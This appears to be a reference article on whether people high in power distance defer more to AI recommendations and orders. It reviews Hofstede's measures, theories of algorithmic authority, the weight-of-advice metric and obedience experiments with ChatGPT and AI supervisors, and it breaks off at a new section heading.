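# Power distance and deference to algorithmic authority

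## What is power distance, and what does the hypothesis about AI advice claim?

Power distance is the extent to which the less powerful people in a society accept and expect an unequal distribution of power. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede made it one of the dimensions on which he compared national cultures, using questionnaires completed by IBM employees. Subordinates in high power distance cultures expect the boss to decide and think it improper to argue, while those in low power distance cultures expect the boss to consult them and object when they disagree.

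Researchers have since applied the idea to artificial intelligence. AI systems now recommend diagnoses, credit decisions and driving routes, and their recommendations are often labelled as coming from an expert system, a hospital-approved tool or a ministry service. According to a common hypothesis, people who accept hierarchy will treat a recommendation with such a label less as advice and more as an instruction. Testing this requires a measure of power distance, some idea of what authority a machine can have, and a way to distinguish obeying an instruction from finding advice convincing.

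### A score for countries and a questionnaire for persons

Hofstede's power distance index is a country-level measure based on three survey questions. One asked how often employees were afraid to express disagreement with their managers, and a reference entry from EBSCO describes this question as the most central. The other two asked what style of manager employees had and what style they would prefer, with options from autocratic through paternalistic and consultative to democratic. Hofstede averaged the answers within each country and combined the averages with a formula. A country scores high when its employees report fear of disagreeing, describe their managers as autocratic or paternalistic, and seldom prefer a consultative manager.

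The scale runs roughly from 0 to 100. In the 1997 table that LibreTexts' *Hofstedes dimensions of culture theory* reproduces, Malaysia has the highest score at 104, India has 77, and Great Britain and Germany each have 35. Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones's *Culture and International Usability Testing* gives the United States 40. The scores are not percentages, since Malaysia's is above 100. Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture*, a page on his official site, includes a caution that the numbers have no real meaning in themselves and that the worldwide pattern is what matters. India's 77 places it well above the United States in a ranking, but it does not mean that Indians are about twice as deferential as Americans.

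It also does not describe any particular Indian, partly because people within a country differ, but also because the three answers behind the index go together only at the country level. In *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research*, Brewer and Venaik (2014) report that the correlations among these answers have a mean size of 0.50 across the averages of 53 countries, but only 0.05 across individual employees. Countries whose employees fear contradicting the boss also tend to be countries whose employees report autocratic bosses, but one employee's fear is almost no guide to how that employee answered the other two questions. The index therefore describes only countries. Hofstede agreed, and Brewer and Venaik quote him and Michael Minkov calling his dimensions "meaningless as descriptors of individuals".

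To study individuals, researchers use a different instrument that measures power distance orientation, a person's own acceptance of hierarchy. Information systems researchers often use a scale by Mark Srite and Elena Karahanna. Respondents rate how much they agree with each of its six items, which Gupta, Parra and Dennehy (2021) print in *Questioning Racial and Gender Bias in AI-based Recommendations*. One item is "Employees should not question their manager's decisions," and another is "Managers should make most decisions without consulting subordinates."

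Every item on the scale is about managers and the people below them, and none mentions a computer. A study that uses the scale to predict how people treat AI assumes that their attitude towards bosses carries over to software. The items also cover more than obedience. One is about whether senior managers deserve more benefits and privileges, and another is about whether they should hand repetitive work to subordinates. A person could agree with both and still argue with every instruction. A respondent who is a manager may agree that managers should decide alone because he likes deciding, not because he likes being told what to do. Answers to the items are statistically consistent with one another (the scale's reliability coefficient was 0.90 in the survey by Gupta and colleagues, against a usual minimum of 0.70), but this does not show that the scale measures a readiness to obey.

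People within a single country also vary widely in power distance. Gupta and colleagues surveyed 387 people in the United States and found averages close to 3 on each item, with standard deviations between 1.24 and 1.32 points. Giving everyone the American score of 40 would ignore that variation. Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones kept country and individual scores separate in their experiment with Indian graduate students. They used the country ranking to describe India and gave each student a questionnaire to check that the two experimental groups did not differ.

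### What authority an algorithm can have

Discussions of algorithmic authority usually start from a 2009 blog post by Clay Shirky, a writer on internet culture, which P2P Foundation's *The emergence of algorithmic authority* quotes at length. Shirky defined algorithmic authority as the decision to treat as authoritative an unmanaged process that extracts value from diverse, untrustworthy sources, without a person vouching for the result. He had in mind Google's search ranking and, with some hesitation, Wikipedia.

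Shirky described algorithmic authority as growing in stages. At first, a process that combines material from many unvetted sources is only a tool. People come to trust it because it gives good results. Then they notice that others in their group trust it too, and the group begins to treat looking something up there as answering the question. This last step turns a reliable tool into an authority. A blog post titled *Legal and Algorithmic Authority* quotes Shirky's short definition of an authoritative source as one that "you and other members of your reference group trust together". On this view, authority is an agreement among users and doesn't require anyone to rank above anyone else. A source can have enough authority to settle a bar bet but not enough for a dissertation.

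Lustig and Nardi (2015), in *Algorithmic Authority*, widened the concept to include action as well as information. They define it as trust in algorithms to direct what people do and to verify information, in place of trusting or preferring human authority. They take the word "authority" from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for power that people regard as legitimate, without coercion or the threat of violence. A 2016 conference panel of the same title also focused on action, listing cases such as evaluating job performance, hiring and firing.

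Lustig and Nardi developed their definition from a survey of 510 users of the digital currency Bitcoin and interviews with 22, and these users fit the power distance hypothesis awkwardly. Many preferred the currency's code to banks and governments, which they thought untrustworthy, and 59 per cent of those who gave a political label chose "libertarian". The survey was about Bitcoin, not hierarchy at work, so it yields no power distance scores, but these users hardly seem like people who defer to their superiors. They gave an algorithm authority partly to escape human authority, though they also kept using their own judgment and thought human oversight necessary. People can therefore have a high regard for algorithms without a high regard for hierarchy, and a study has to measure both before it can relate them.

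The newest version of the concept describes a tendency in the individual. Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, use the word "algority" for a person's propensity to treat an algorithm's output as authoritative in situations where they might otherwise defer to a human expert. They mean epistemic authority, which concerns what is true and therefore what it would be better to do. They surveyed 610 people, starting with computer science students in Milan and letting the questionnaire spread by word of mouth. Respondents who trusted automation more also leaned slightly further towards AI on most of the questions (correlations between 0.15 and 0.26). A few items on respect for authority in general correlated significantly with only one answer, about criminal judgments, where people who cared more about authority were slightly less willing to have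 an AI decide (−0.11). The survey measured attitudes to imagined cases, and respect for authority is not quite power distance, but the result is still a reason not to assume that "authority" means the same thing in both halves of the hypothesis.

People may follow advice because it comes from an expert, such as a cardiologist, or from someone who holds an official position, such as a tax inspector. Labels on AI systems can invoke either kind of authority, or both, as when a health ministry endorses a diagnostic tool. Power distance is mainly about position in a hierarchy, which suggests that people who accept hierarchy will respond more to official backing than to a claim of expertise. Most statements of the hypothesis don't distinguish between the two. This reference uses "authority framing" to mean presenting a system as expert, senior or officially backed without changing its advice.

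### Advice and directives

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained how an instruction differs from advice, most fully in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Advice adds to the considerations a person already has. If a friend recommends a restaurant, for example, the person weighs the recommendation along with the price and the distance. An instruction is also a reason to act, but it replaces at least some of the reasons the person would otherwise have weighed. Raz called such reasons pre-emptive.

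His standard example is an arbitrator. Two people in a dispute agree to let a third person weigh the considerations on each side and decide. If one of them then weighs the ruling alongside those same considerations and decides afresh, the arbitration has achieved nothing, and that person has counted the considerations twice, once on their own and once as part of the ruling. Accepting the arbitrator's authority means no longer acting on one's own view of the merits, though one may still hold that view.

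Raz argued that authority is normally legitimate when people act better, by the reasons that apply to them, if they follow its directives than if they try to judge for themselves. The hypothesis about AI requires only the psychological claim that some people may *treat* a recommendation as pre-emptive, whether or not they should. By Raz's standard, obedience is not always a mistake. A patient who cannot interpret a scan, for example, may be right to let a good system settle the question. The concern is over-reliance, which means following a system when it is wrong and one's own judgment would have been better.

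An observer cannot see whether a recommendation has replaced someone's reasons or joined them. There are outward signs, though, and each has an innocent explanation:

- The person adopts the recommendation in full, with no compromise between it and his or her earlier view. But someone who had no idea of the answer to begin with would do the same, and sensibly.
- The person follows bad advice as readily as good. This is the strongest of the signs, since weighing reasons means that worse reasons count for less. It has a limit, which Raz himself pointed out with a long sum: a total can be wrong by thousands and nobody will notice without redoing the addition, while a tiny error may be obvious at a glance. People who accept an authority can still balk at a glaring mistake. A good test uses an error that a participant would catch by thinking the problem through, and only by doing so.
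- The person reports an obligation, a sense that the system's answer was not his or hers to refuse. Self-reports are easy to collect and easy to distort, because "I had to" is also what people offer as an excuse afterwards.

It would be hard to describe a person who showed all of these at once as taking advice. Any one of them alone leaves doubt, and the most common measure in experiments captures only the first.

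### How far advice moves people

That measure is the weight of advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. The weight is the share of the gap between the first estimate and the advice that the participant closes:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a hospital planner expects 100 patients next week, an AI system forecasts 140, and the planner settles on 120. The gap was 40 and the planner moved 20, so the weight is 20/40 = 0.5. Ignoring the forecast would give 0, and adopting it would give 1. Moving away from the forecast would give a negative value, and overshooting it would give a value above 1. Researchers often trim or drop such cases. If the advice equals the first estimate, the gap is zero and the weight is undefined. For a recommendation without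 numbers, such as whether to grant a loan, the nearest equivalent is the share of people who switch to the system's answer.

A high weight is not by itself a sign of deference, which means putting another's judgment in place of one's own because of who gives it and not because of the reasons offered. Sometimes a high weight is simply correct. If the planner's errors and the system's errors are independent, and neither tends to run high or low, the weight that makes the final answer most accurate on average (in the sense of the smallest expected squared error) is

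$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_{\text{person}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{person}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{system}}^2}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that party's errors. With equally accurate parties this gives 0.5, exactly what the planner did. If the planner's error variance is three times the system's, it gives 0.75. So a person who gives more weight to a system labelled "expert" may only be drawing the reasonable conclusion that experts make smaller errors.

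The average weight people give to advice can also hide whether they treat it as advice or as a directive. Ten people who each move halfway toward it have a mean weight of 0.5, and all of them are weighing the advice. The mean is also 0.5 if five people adopt the advice completely and five ignore it, but the five who adopt it may be obeying. The spread of individual weights is therefore more informative here than the average.

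### The hypothesis as an interaction

The testable form of the hypothesis is that authority framing should raise compliance more where power distance is high. Compliance here means doing what the system recommends, whatever the motive. The predicted pattern is a statistical interaction, in which the size of one factor's effect depends on another factor.

The following figures are invented. Participants get the same advice from the same system, which has a neutral label for some and an expert label for the others.

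| Mean weight of advice (invented figures) | Neutral label | Expert label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower power distance | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Higher power distance | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The expert label moves both groups, but it moves the second group by 0.15 more, and that 0.15 is the quantity the hypothesis is about. Written as an equation, with $F$ equal to 1 under the expert label and $H$ equal to 1 in the higher group, the table is

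$$W = 0.35 + 0.10F + 0.05H + 0.15FH$$

and the hypothesis predicts that the last coefficient is above zero.

Following AI advice more overall does not show that people with high power distance respond more strongly to authority. In the table, their average weight on the advice across the two labels is 0.525, against 0.40 for the lower group. Their average would also be 0.525 in a different invented result where they gave the advice a weight of 0.475 under the neutral label and 0.575 under the expert one. If the expert label also added 0.10 in the lower group, the higher group would follow the system more but respond to authority no differently. They might have less confidence in their own estimates, more faith in technology, or a wish to be polite to the researcher, none of which involves treating the machine as a superior. Politeness is a plausible explanation because when Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones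 had 16 Indian students review a flawed website, those who spoke to an Indian interviewer reported more problems than those who spoke to an American one.

The simple test can also fail in the other direction. If the higher group rose from 0.20 to 0.45 while the lower group still rose from 0.35 to 0.45, people with high power distance would follow the system less on average (0.325 against 0.40), but the interaction would still be 0.15. A wary public that pays attention only once the ministry has put its name on the product would produce this pattern, which would support the hypothesis.

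Published predictions still often take the simpler form. Gupta and colleagues expected people with high power distance values to be less inclined to question AI recommendations that show racial or gender bias. They reasoned that such people accept inequality and obey those with power. Their survey found no such relation. Whatever the result, the survey could not have settled the interaction, because none of its scenarios came in two versions that differed only in who stood behind the system.

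Part of the reason for the gap is that an interaction takes more participants to detect than an average effect. An interaction is a difference between two differences, and in a balanced experiment its standard error is twice that of the label's average effect. In the table, the average effect is 0.175 and the interaction is 0.15, so a study would need more than five times as many participants to detect the interaction as reliably as the average effect. A small experiment that finds no interaction is therefore very weak evidence that none exists.

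The word "where" in the hypothesis is also ambiguous. It could refer to people, so that within one country those who accept hierarchy respond more to the label, or to countries, so that the label has a larger effect in India than in Britain. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, if offices in one country punished people who contradicted an official system, even employees who don't personally favor hierarchy would go along with it.

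A positive interaction at either level would show a difference in compliance, but not that anyone had taken the advice as a directive, since people who accept hierarchy may simply believe that officially approved advice is more likely to be accurate. To separate belief from obedience, an experiment would have to vary the quality of the advice as well as the label. People who treat the label as evidence should move less towards a forecast that their own reasoning shows to be wrong, while people who treat it as an order should move just as far as towards a sound one.

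## Why might deference to superiors extend to a machine, or fail to?

The argument for expecting power distance to matter with AI has four steps:

1. People apply to computers the social rules they apply to each other.
2. Those rules include obeying people who show signs of rank or expertise.
3. People high in power distance respond more strongly to such signs.
4. So an AI that shows them will gain more compliance from people high in power distance than from others.

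The third step is the weakest. Studies with human authorities have found evidence both for and against it. The first step has also become less certain since an attempt to replicate its best-known experiment failed in 2023. Even if the first three steps hold, the fourth follows only if people see the AI as ranking above them. They may instead see it as a representative of an institution, or as an assistant.

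### Social rules and computers

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford University, built a research programme on the idea that computers are social actors, meaning that people respond socially to a computer even though they know it is a machine. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) called people's dealings with computers and television "fundamentally social and natural", and claimed that everyone responds this way and that thinking about it does not stop them. They argued that people react automatically when a machine praises or thanks them because, for most of human history, only living creatures did so. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) called these responses mindless, and argued that neither a belief that machines are human-like nor a deliberate decision to be sociable could explain them.

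The best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A desktop computer taught each participant some facts about American culture, gave a test, and then praised its own teaching. The participant then rated the first computer's performance, either on that same computer or on an identical one in another room. People usually rate an interviewer more kindly when he asks about himself than when someone else asks. Nass's participants, ten in each group, treated the computer the same way, giving it an average rating of 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other.

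Being polite to a machine is different from obeying it, though, because participants lose nothing by giving a generous rating but can lose a lot by following a bad recommendation. Another result from the programme is more relevant to authority. Nass and Moon report that people thought a "specialist" television set gave better content than a "generalist" one, which suggests that a claim of expertise can make people judge a machine more favourably. But a review of *The Media Equation* on Paul Dourish's website objects that this result may reveal more about American broadcasting than about how people respond to technology.

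A commanding manner may not affect people the way a claim of expertise does. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) used a few simple cues to give computers a dominant or submissive personality, then tested whether 48 people preferred a computer with a personality like their own. They concluded that people respond to these personalities as they would to similar human ones. If users do prefer computers like themselves, an assertive AI should appeal most to assertive users, who may not be the people most willing to take orders.

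The politeness result did not replicate in a larger experiment. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the study with 132 participants, following the original scripts, and found an average rating of 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new to them. Another possible explanation is that participants in 2022 assumed the two computers shared data over a network, and so were polite to both.

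This failure is weak evidence about current AI, because the computer in the experiment called itself "this computer" and avoided any language suggesting a self, whereas a chatbot holds a conversation. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* cites the failed replication but still predicts that the effect will apply to large language models, because they are new and give richer social cues. If novelty alone explains the effect, however, any resulting deference should fade as people get used to chatbots.

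Dourish's site also raises the possibility that people attribute a computer's social behaviour to its programmer and are responding to that person. If so, a citizen who obeys a ministry's chatbot may simply be obeying the ministry, and the argument doesn't need to assume that people respond socially to the machine itself.

Reeves and Nass claimed that everyone applies social rules to media. If so, this tendency can't explain a difference between people high and low in power distance. Any difference must come from what those rules are and how strongly each person holds them.

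### Which kinds of power an AI can hold

The second step draws on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of 1961 and 1962, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Far more participants continued than outsiders had predicted. Psychologists and philosophers have since argued about why the experimenter had such power. *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) reviews this dispute, which centers on the difference between being *in* authority (in charge) and being *an* authority (knowledgeable about something).

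Milgram at first held that his experimenter's authority came from a perceived right to control what participants did. Some of his own evidence fits the view that it came from perceived expertise. One participant stopped at 255 volts. When the experimenter assured him that the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage, he replied that he was an electrical engineer and knew what shocks do. He was disputing the experimenter's knowledge, not his right to give instructions. In 1983 Milgram accepted that the experimenter had both kinds of authority.

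The social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven had already sorted social power by its source. Their scheme, in the six-part form that Blass uses, covers people, and the last column below extends it to AI by inference.

| Base of power | Why people comply | What an AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | They think the source knows more than they do | A good record, or a label that implies one |
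| Informational | They find the content itself convincing | Good reasons or evidence |
| Legitimate | They think the source has a right to direct them | Someone with authority to confer that right |
| Reward | They expect a benefit from the source | An employer or state that attaches benefits to its output |
| Coercive | They fear a penalty | An employer or state that attaches penalties to its output |
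| Referent | They like or identify with the source | A personality that users admire |

An AI can have expert power once people believe it is good at the task. But no amount of accuracy gives it legitimate power, the right to tell people what to do. A warehouse's scheduling program has that right only because the employer has told staff to follow its schedule. If the employer also docks the pay of workers who ignore it, the program carries the employer's coercive power. Even workers who detest hierarchy will then comply, so their compliance provides little evidence about power distance.

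Informational power doesn't belong in the argument at all, since following good reasons is not deference.

When people obey a human authority, observers have trouble telling whether expertise or legitimacy is the reason. Blass showed students an edited film of one of Milgram's participants obeying up to 180 volts and asked them to rank six explanations, one for each base of power. Expertise ranked first (average rank 2.31), followed by legitimacy (2.40), fear of bad consequences, and the persuasiveness of the information, but the differences among these four were not statistically significant. Blass's reported degrees of freedom imply only 35 students, who were guessing about a stranger's motives some 30 years after the event. Still, the result fits Milgram's later view that the two kinds of authority worked together.

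Software can have expertise without holding any office, so the two are easier to separate. In *Who is the Expert?*, Hou and Jung (2021) had American online workers rate the power of algorithms and human advisers on a questionnaire based on French and Raven's scheme. They left out questions that people could answer only after long acquaintance, so they did not measure reward or coercive power. In their first experiment, participants gave the AI 15.4 for expert power and 12.1 for legitimate power, each the sum of three seven-point ratings. Of the four bases of power they measured, only expert power fully accounted for why one kind of adviser had more influence than the other.

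An AI has less rank than any other kind of power until a person or organisation grants it some. This is a problem for the hypothesis that deference to superiors extends to machines. An AI most easily gains power through expertise, and people low in power distance have just as much reason to respect expertise as people high in it.

### Whether power distance strengthens the effect of authority

*Voice or Consistency* describes people high in power distance as thinking a superior is entitled to decide alone. The rationale for the third step is that such people should need fewer reasons from that superior before they comply.

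Comparisons between countries give this some support. *Power Distance, Uncertainty Avoidance and the Effects of Source Credibility* (De Meulenaer, De Pelsmacker and Dens, 2018) reviews two of them. Thailand has higher power distance than Canada, and Pornpitakpan and Francis found that the expertise of an advertisement's source had more effect on Thais, while the strength of its arguments had more effect on Canadians. France has higher power distance than the Netherlands, and Hornikx and Hoeken found that weak expert evidence persuaded French participants as much as strong expert evidence did, whereas strong evidence persuaded Dutch participants more.

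The French result is more telling, because a person who follows weak expertise as readily as strong seems to be deferring. The findings are mixed, though. According to *Cultural differences in the persuasiveness of normatively strong and normatively weak expert evidence* (2006), an earlier experiment by Hornikx and Hoeken found expert evidence relatively more persuasive to the French than to the Dutch. But the French in their first study were not more swayed by experts than by statistics, as the researchers had expected them to be. Countries also differ in ways other than power distance. Thais are higher than Canadians in uncertainty avoidance, a discomfort with ambiguity, which alone could make people want an expert's opinion.

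De Meulenaer and colleagues therefore measured each participant's power distance. They showed 816 people in Ireland and Belgium a warning about an invented mosquito, with either a doctor or a patient as the spokesperson, and asked whether they would follow its recommendation. A more credible spokesperson made people more confident that the precaution would work and that they could carry it out, which made them more willing to follow it. This effect was stronger among people with low power distance, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

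Every version of the warning carried the World Health Organization's logo, so even the patient seemed to have official backing. People who look for rank may have relied on the logo and given less weight to the spokesperson's credibility. The experiment can't test this explanation because it did not vary the logo.

In four studies reported in *Cultural Values and Authority Relations*, Tyler, Lind and Huo (2000) asked students and employees from the United States, Germany, Hong Kong and Japan about real dealings with authorities. In two of the studies, employees recalled a recent dispute or problem involving a supervisor and said how willing they had been to accept the supervisor's decision. Once the researchers controlled for how favourable the decision was and how well the supervisor had treated the employee, power distance had almost no relation to acceptance (standardised coefficients of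 −0.02 and 0.01). If people high in power distance simply obeyed, they would have been more willing to accept the decision.

It did affect what acceptance depended on. In the fourth study, which covered employees of several ethnic groups in the United States, the coefficients were:

| Predictor of accepting the decision | Lower power distance | Higher power distance |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable outcome | 0.22 | 0.59 |
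| Respectful, fair treatment | 0.71 | 0.31 |

Employees who accepted hierarchy were more willing to accept the boss's decision when it suited them, and cared less about how the boss had behaved. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they accept whatever their superiors decide. If the same pattern held for AI, a courteous, transparent system would win over people low in power distance, while people high in it would mainly consider whether the recommendation was good for them.

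Tyler and colleagues call their power distance scales weak, and a weak measure tends to shrink any direct relation towards zero, so the two near-zero coefficients don't rule one out. They also expected people high in power distance to respond well to procedures that let the authority impose a decision. But the support for the third step comes from comparing countries, and the two projects that measured individuals add little to it.

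### Three roles for an AI

Suppose the third step is true after all. What it implies for AI depends on where the person thinks the AI stands.

**The AI as a superior.** A courier whose app assigns each delivery, or an employee whose shifts are set by a program, may see the software as a boss. If so, the original hypothesis applies directly, and higher power distance should mean more compliance. But the person would have to accept that the software has a right to direct them, not just think it is clever.

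**The AI as the voice of an institution.** A tax office's chatbot has whatever standing the tax office has. Official backing should therefore raise compliance only among people who respect the institution, and it may put off those who don't. Many of the Bitcoin users Lustig and Nardi surveyed distrusted banks and governments, so a central bank's endorsement would presumably not have improved their opinion of the currency's code.

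This adds a third factor to the interaction. Let $R$ equal 1 for people who respect the institution and 0 for those who do not, and let $H$ equal 1 for higher power distance, as before. With invented figures, the change in weight of advice that the official label produces might be

$$\text{effect of the label} = -0.05 + 0.15R + 0.15HR$$

Among people who respect the institution, the label adds 0.10 at lower power distance and 0.25 at higher power distance. Among everyone else, it subtracts 0.05 at either level. If half of each group respects the institution, researchers who don't account for respect will find a difference of 0.075 between the groups instead of 0.15. In a country where hardly anyone respects the ministry, they will find a difference near zero and may conclude that power distance is irrelevant.

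**The AI as a tool or subordinate.** A senior doctor may regard a diagnostic program as an assistant. Someone who cares about rank may resent instructions from a subordinate, in which case higher power distance would go with less compliance. Questionnaires for power distance orientation include the statement that managers should make decisions without consulting subordinates. A manager who agrees has little reason to consult a program that he regards as a subordinate. If people who accept hierarchy resisted highly autonomous algorithms in particular, that would also fit this explanation, because the more a program decides for itself, the more it seems to overstep its role.

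The reversal is an inference from what rank means to people, and it depends on users seeing the AI as more than an instrument. If they see it as they would a calculator, which doesn't make them feel outranked, power distance should make no difference in either direction, and resistance should appear only when the AI starts giving them instructions.

People can also disagree about the role of the same system. A junior nurse may take a diagnostic program's advice as coming from the hospital, while the senior doctor treats the program as an assistant. Suppose that power distance adds 0.15 to the weight of advice for half of a sample and subtracts 0.15 for the other half. The average effect is zero, even though power distance affects everyone in the sample.

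With three roles available, a researcher can explain a positive, null or negative result after the fact. The roles produce real predictions only if the experimenter assigns one beforehand, or asks participants how they see the system before looking at whether they followed it.

### Trust in institutions and civic honesty in eight countries

The institutional role depends on people doing what an institution asks because they respect it, and doing so more at high power distance. D'Ottone, Travaglino and colleagues (2025) provide relevant evidence in *When Confidence in Institutions Backfires*, though their study did not involve AI. They surveyed 2,088 people in the United States, Britain, Italy, Germany, South Korea, Japan, Chile and Colombia, with 256 to 277 from each country.

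The survey measured power distance orientation by asking people to rate statements such as one saying that people in lower positions should not disagree with decisions made by those in higher positions. It measured institutional trust by asking how much confidence they had in the police, parliament, the civil service, the government, political parties and the courts. It measured civic honesty by asking how justifiable it is to claim benefits one isn't entitled to, dodge a fare on public transport, cheat on taxes or accept a bribe. The researchers adjusted for age, gender, political orientation and people's sense of their own social standing. They also removed differences between countries, so the results compare people within the same country.

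Confidence in institutions had no significant relation to civic honesty overall, but the relation varied with power distance orientation. Greater confidence went with more civic honesty among people one standard deviation below the mean in power distance orientation (a coefficient of 0.228) and with less among people one standard deviation above it (−0.293). In the latter group, people who trusted their institutions more were readier to excuse cheating those institutions.

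D'Ottone and colleagues attribute this to how such people may view authorities. Earlier research suggests that people high in power distance tend to see those at the top as entitled to privileges and perhaps corrupt. If they also regard the powerful as legitimate, they may adopt the norms they believe the powerful follow. But the survey did not ask whether people thought their officials were corrupt or whether they had adopted officials' norms, so the explanation is untested.

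Some of the pattern could also arise if enough respondents tended to tick higher numbers whatever the question. All three sets of questions used scales on which a higher number meant more agreement, more confidence or more justification of cheating, so these respondents would look hierarchical, trusting and dishonest at once.

"High" power distance is also relative here. The average answer was 2.17 on a scale from 1 to 7 (standard deviation 1.36). One standard deviation above the average is about 3.5, which is still on the disagreeing side of the midpoint, and one below is about 0.8, which is lower than anyone could score. The contrast is between people who reject hierarchy outright and people who reject it mildly, and it may not extend to those who embrace hierarchy.

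The result casts doubt on the assumption that people who trust an institution will obey an AI that speaks for it, especially if they accept hierarchy. Trusting the government and accepting one's place beneath it went with a weaker commitment to rules that the government officially wants people to keep. If this carried over to a tax office's chatbot, the people who should be most obedient under the hypothesis might be the least inclined to declare their cash income when the chatbot told them to. It may not carry over, because respondents gave opinions about cheating in general and received no instruction. Someone who thinks fare-dodging is excusable might still pay when an inspector asks for a ticket.

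## Do people obey an AI that gives orders?

A test of obedience needs an order that people would rather not carry out, because someone who follows a sensible or pleasant order may just agree with it. Researchers have asked people to throw away money, rename files for over an hour, cut a single parent's pay and give electric shocks. In each case, some participants got the order from a machine and others from a person. Participants sometimes obeyed the machine as much as the person and sometimes clearly less, and the difference depended a lot on who the person was.

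### A pointless rule from ChatGPT

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) reports an online experiment with 977 people in the United States. Each participant saw 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents each, and one coin vanished every second. Participants could press a stop button to save the coins that were left. The screen also showed a minus sign, and the instructions gave a rule that participants should press the button after the sign changed to a plus. The sign changed after 12 seconds, so obeying cost 12 coins, or $1.20 of a possible $2. Participants knew that the sign would change but not when.

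About half of the participants read in their instructions that ChatGPT had chosen the rule. The rest read that another American user of Prolific, the recruitment website, had chosen it. Both statements had some basis in an earlier pilot, in which 28 per cent of 291 Prolific users said they would impose the rule and ChatGPT chose to impose it in 45 of 100 separate chats.

Compliance was almost identical, at 64.3 per cent for ChatGPT's rule and 63.9 per cent for the person's. Suri and colleagues set 6.7 percentage points as the smallest difference that would matter, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference that large in either direction.

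The task removes most of the usual reasons for obeying. Suri and colleagues use a framework that explains rule-following by respect for rules as such, material incentives, concern for other people, and beliefs about what others do and approve of. Here participants had a material incentive to break the rule, and breaking it hurt nobody. Impatience played no part, since people who stopped early still had to wait out the remaining seconds. Nobody could mistake the rule, which was to wait for a plus sign, for advice on how to earn more money. That leaves respect for the rule and beliefs about other people, and both seem to have mattered. About a third of participants said they would follow the rule however many others broke it, and roughly another third said they would follow it only if enough others did.

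So people will give up money to follow an arbitrary rule attributed to ChatGPT, though the amount was small. The researchers paid each participant for one of the study's four parts, chosen at random, so if each part was equally likely, obeying cost about 30 cents on average.

Who gives the order hardly seems to matter in this task, so people's compliance doesn't show that they deferred to ChatGPT. In earlier work with the same coins, Suri and other colleagues found compliance of 58 per cent when the rule came from the experimenter and 55 per cent when it came from another Prolific user. Compliance also changed little when the rule came from a political ally or opponent. The participants may have been respecting rules in general, or trying to please the researchers, who had put the rule on the screen. In either case, the ChatGPT experiment shows that ChatGPT's name did not put people off.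 It can't show that an AI has as much authority as a boss, because the human rule setter was a stranger with no rank.

Participants felt closer to a fellow Prolific user than to ChatGPT, with average ratings of 5.7 and 3.9 on an 11-point scale where they slid two circles together to show closeness. Closeness had no clear effect in the coin task. Participants who felt relatively close to ChatGPT obeyed its rule 66.8 per cent of the time, against 61.7 per cent for those who felt more distant, a gap that could easily be chance. Closeness did predict participants' later answers about whether they would obey if a given share of other people obeyed, or disapproved of disobedience. Each extra point of closeness went with about two percentage points more compliance, whether the rule setter was ChatGPT or a person. This is a correlation, and people who like rules may also like whoever sets them. But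 it fits poorly with the idea that people obey a machine because it seems to stand above them.

### Supervisors who want something unethical

Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) gave the human issuing instructions the rank of supervisor in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*. They ran four experiments with a total of 1,701 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market where most workers are American.

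In the first experiment, participants imagined being a human resources officer at a company in financial trouble. They had to recommend a pay cut for Jamie Williams, a 28-year-old personal assistant and the single parent of a two-year-old. After they proposed a cut between $0 and $5,000, their supervisor told them to make it $4,151, saying that a single parent would probably be absent more often. The supervisor was either Alex Davie, a senior specialist, or CompNet, an AI program. An organisation chart showed the supervisor above the participant, and participants read that the supervisor evaluated their work and decided on promotions and raises.

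Lanz and colleagues measured adherence with the same formula as the weight of advice.

| Experiment | Human supervisor | AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Written instruction | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 2. Spoken instruction, with two versions of the AI | 0.37 | 0.27 (limited mind), 0.27 (advanced mind) |
| 3. Spoken instruction, with two versions of the human | 0.26 (limited mind), 0.42 (advanced mind) | 0.27 |
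| 4. Bonus for a supposedly real person | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The AI was a less effective supervisor than the human, except when compared with the "limited" human in the third experiment. The gap was modest, at a quarter to a third of a standard deviation in the first and last experiments. The AI still moved people roughly a quarter of the way towards a discriminatory decision, so these results don't show that people refuse unethical orders from machines.

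The researchers suspected that people follow a supervisor more readily when they think it has a mind, meaning that it can plan, reason and feel. In the second experiment, they described one AI as powerful and able to experience emotions, and gave it a human-sounding voice. Participants thought it had more of a mind than the other AI, but followed it no more closely. In the third experiment, they described one human supervisor as poor at empathy, planning ahead and thinking things through, and participants followed him no more closely than the AI. This result is more striking than the previous one, but a simpler explanation is that people may have discounted his instruction because they thought he was incompetent.

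Three of the experiments used imaginary scenarios. In the last one, participants believed they were recommending a bonus for a real partner, an unemployed single parent, based on how well the partner would do in a concentration task. The supervisor predicted a poor performance and said the bonus should be 8 cents out of a possible 100. This made the harm seem real, but participants could also earn up to 20 cents for correctly predicting their partner's performance, so some may have moved towards the supervisor's figure because they thought it was accurate, not because they felt they had to.

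All four experiments also gave every participant an unethical order. Without a harmless order for comparison, the results can't show whether people resist an AI's order because it is unethical or because it comes from an AI.

### Supervisors who want something good

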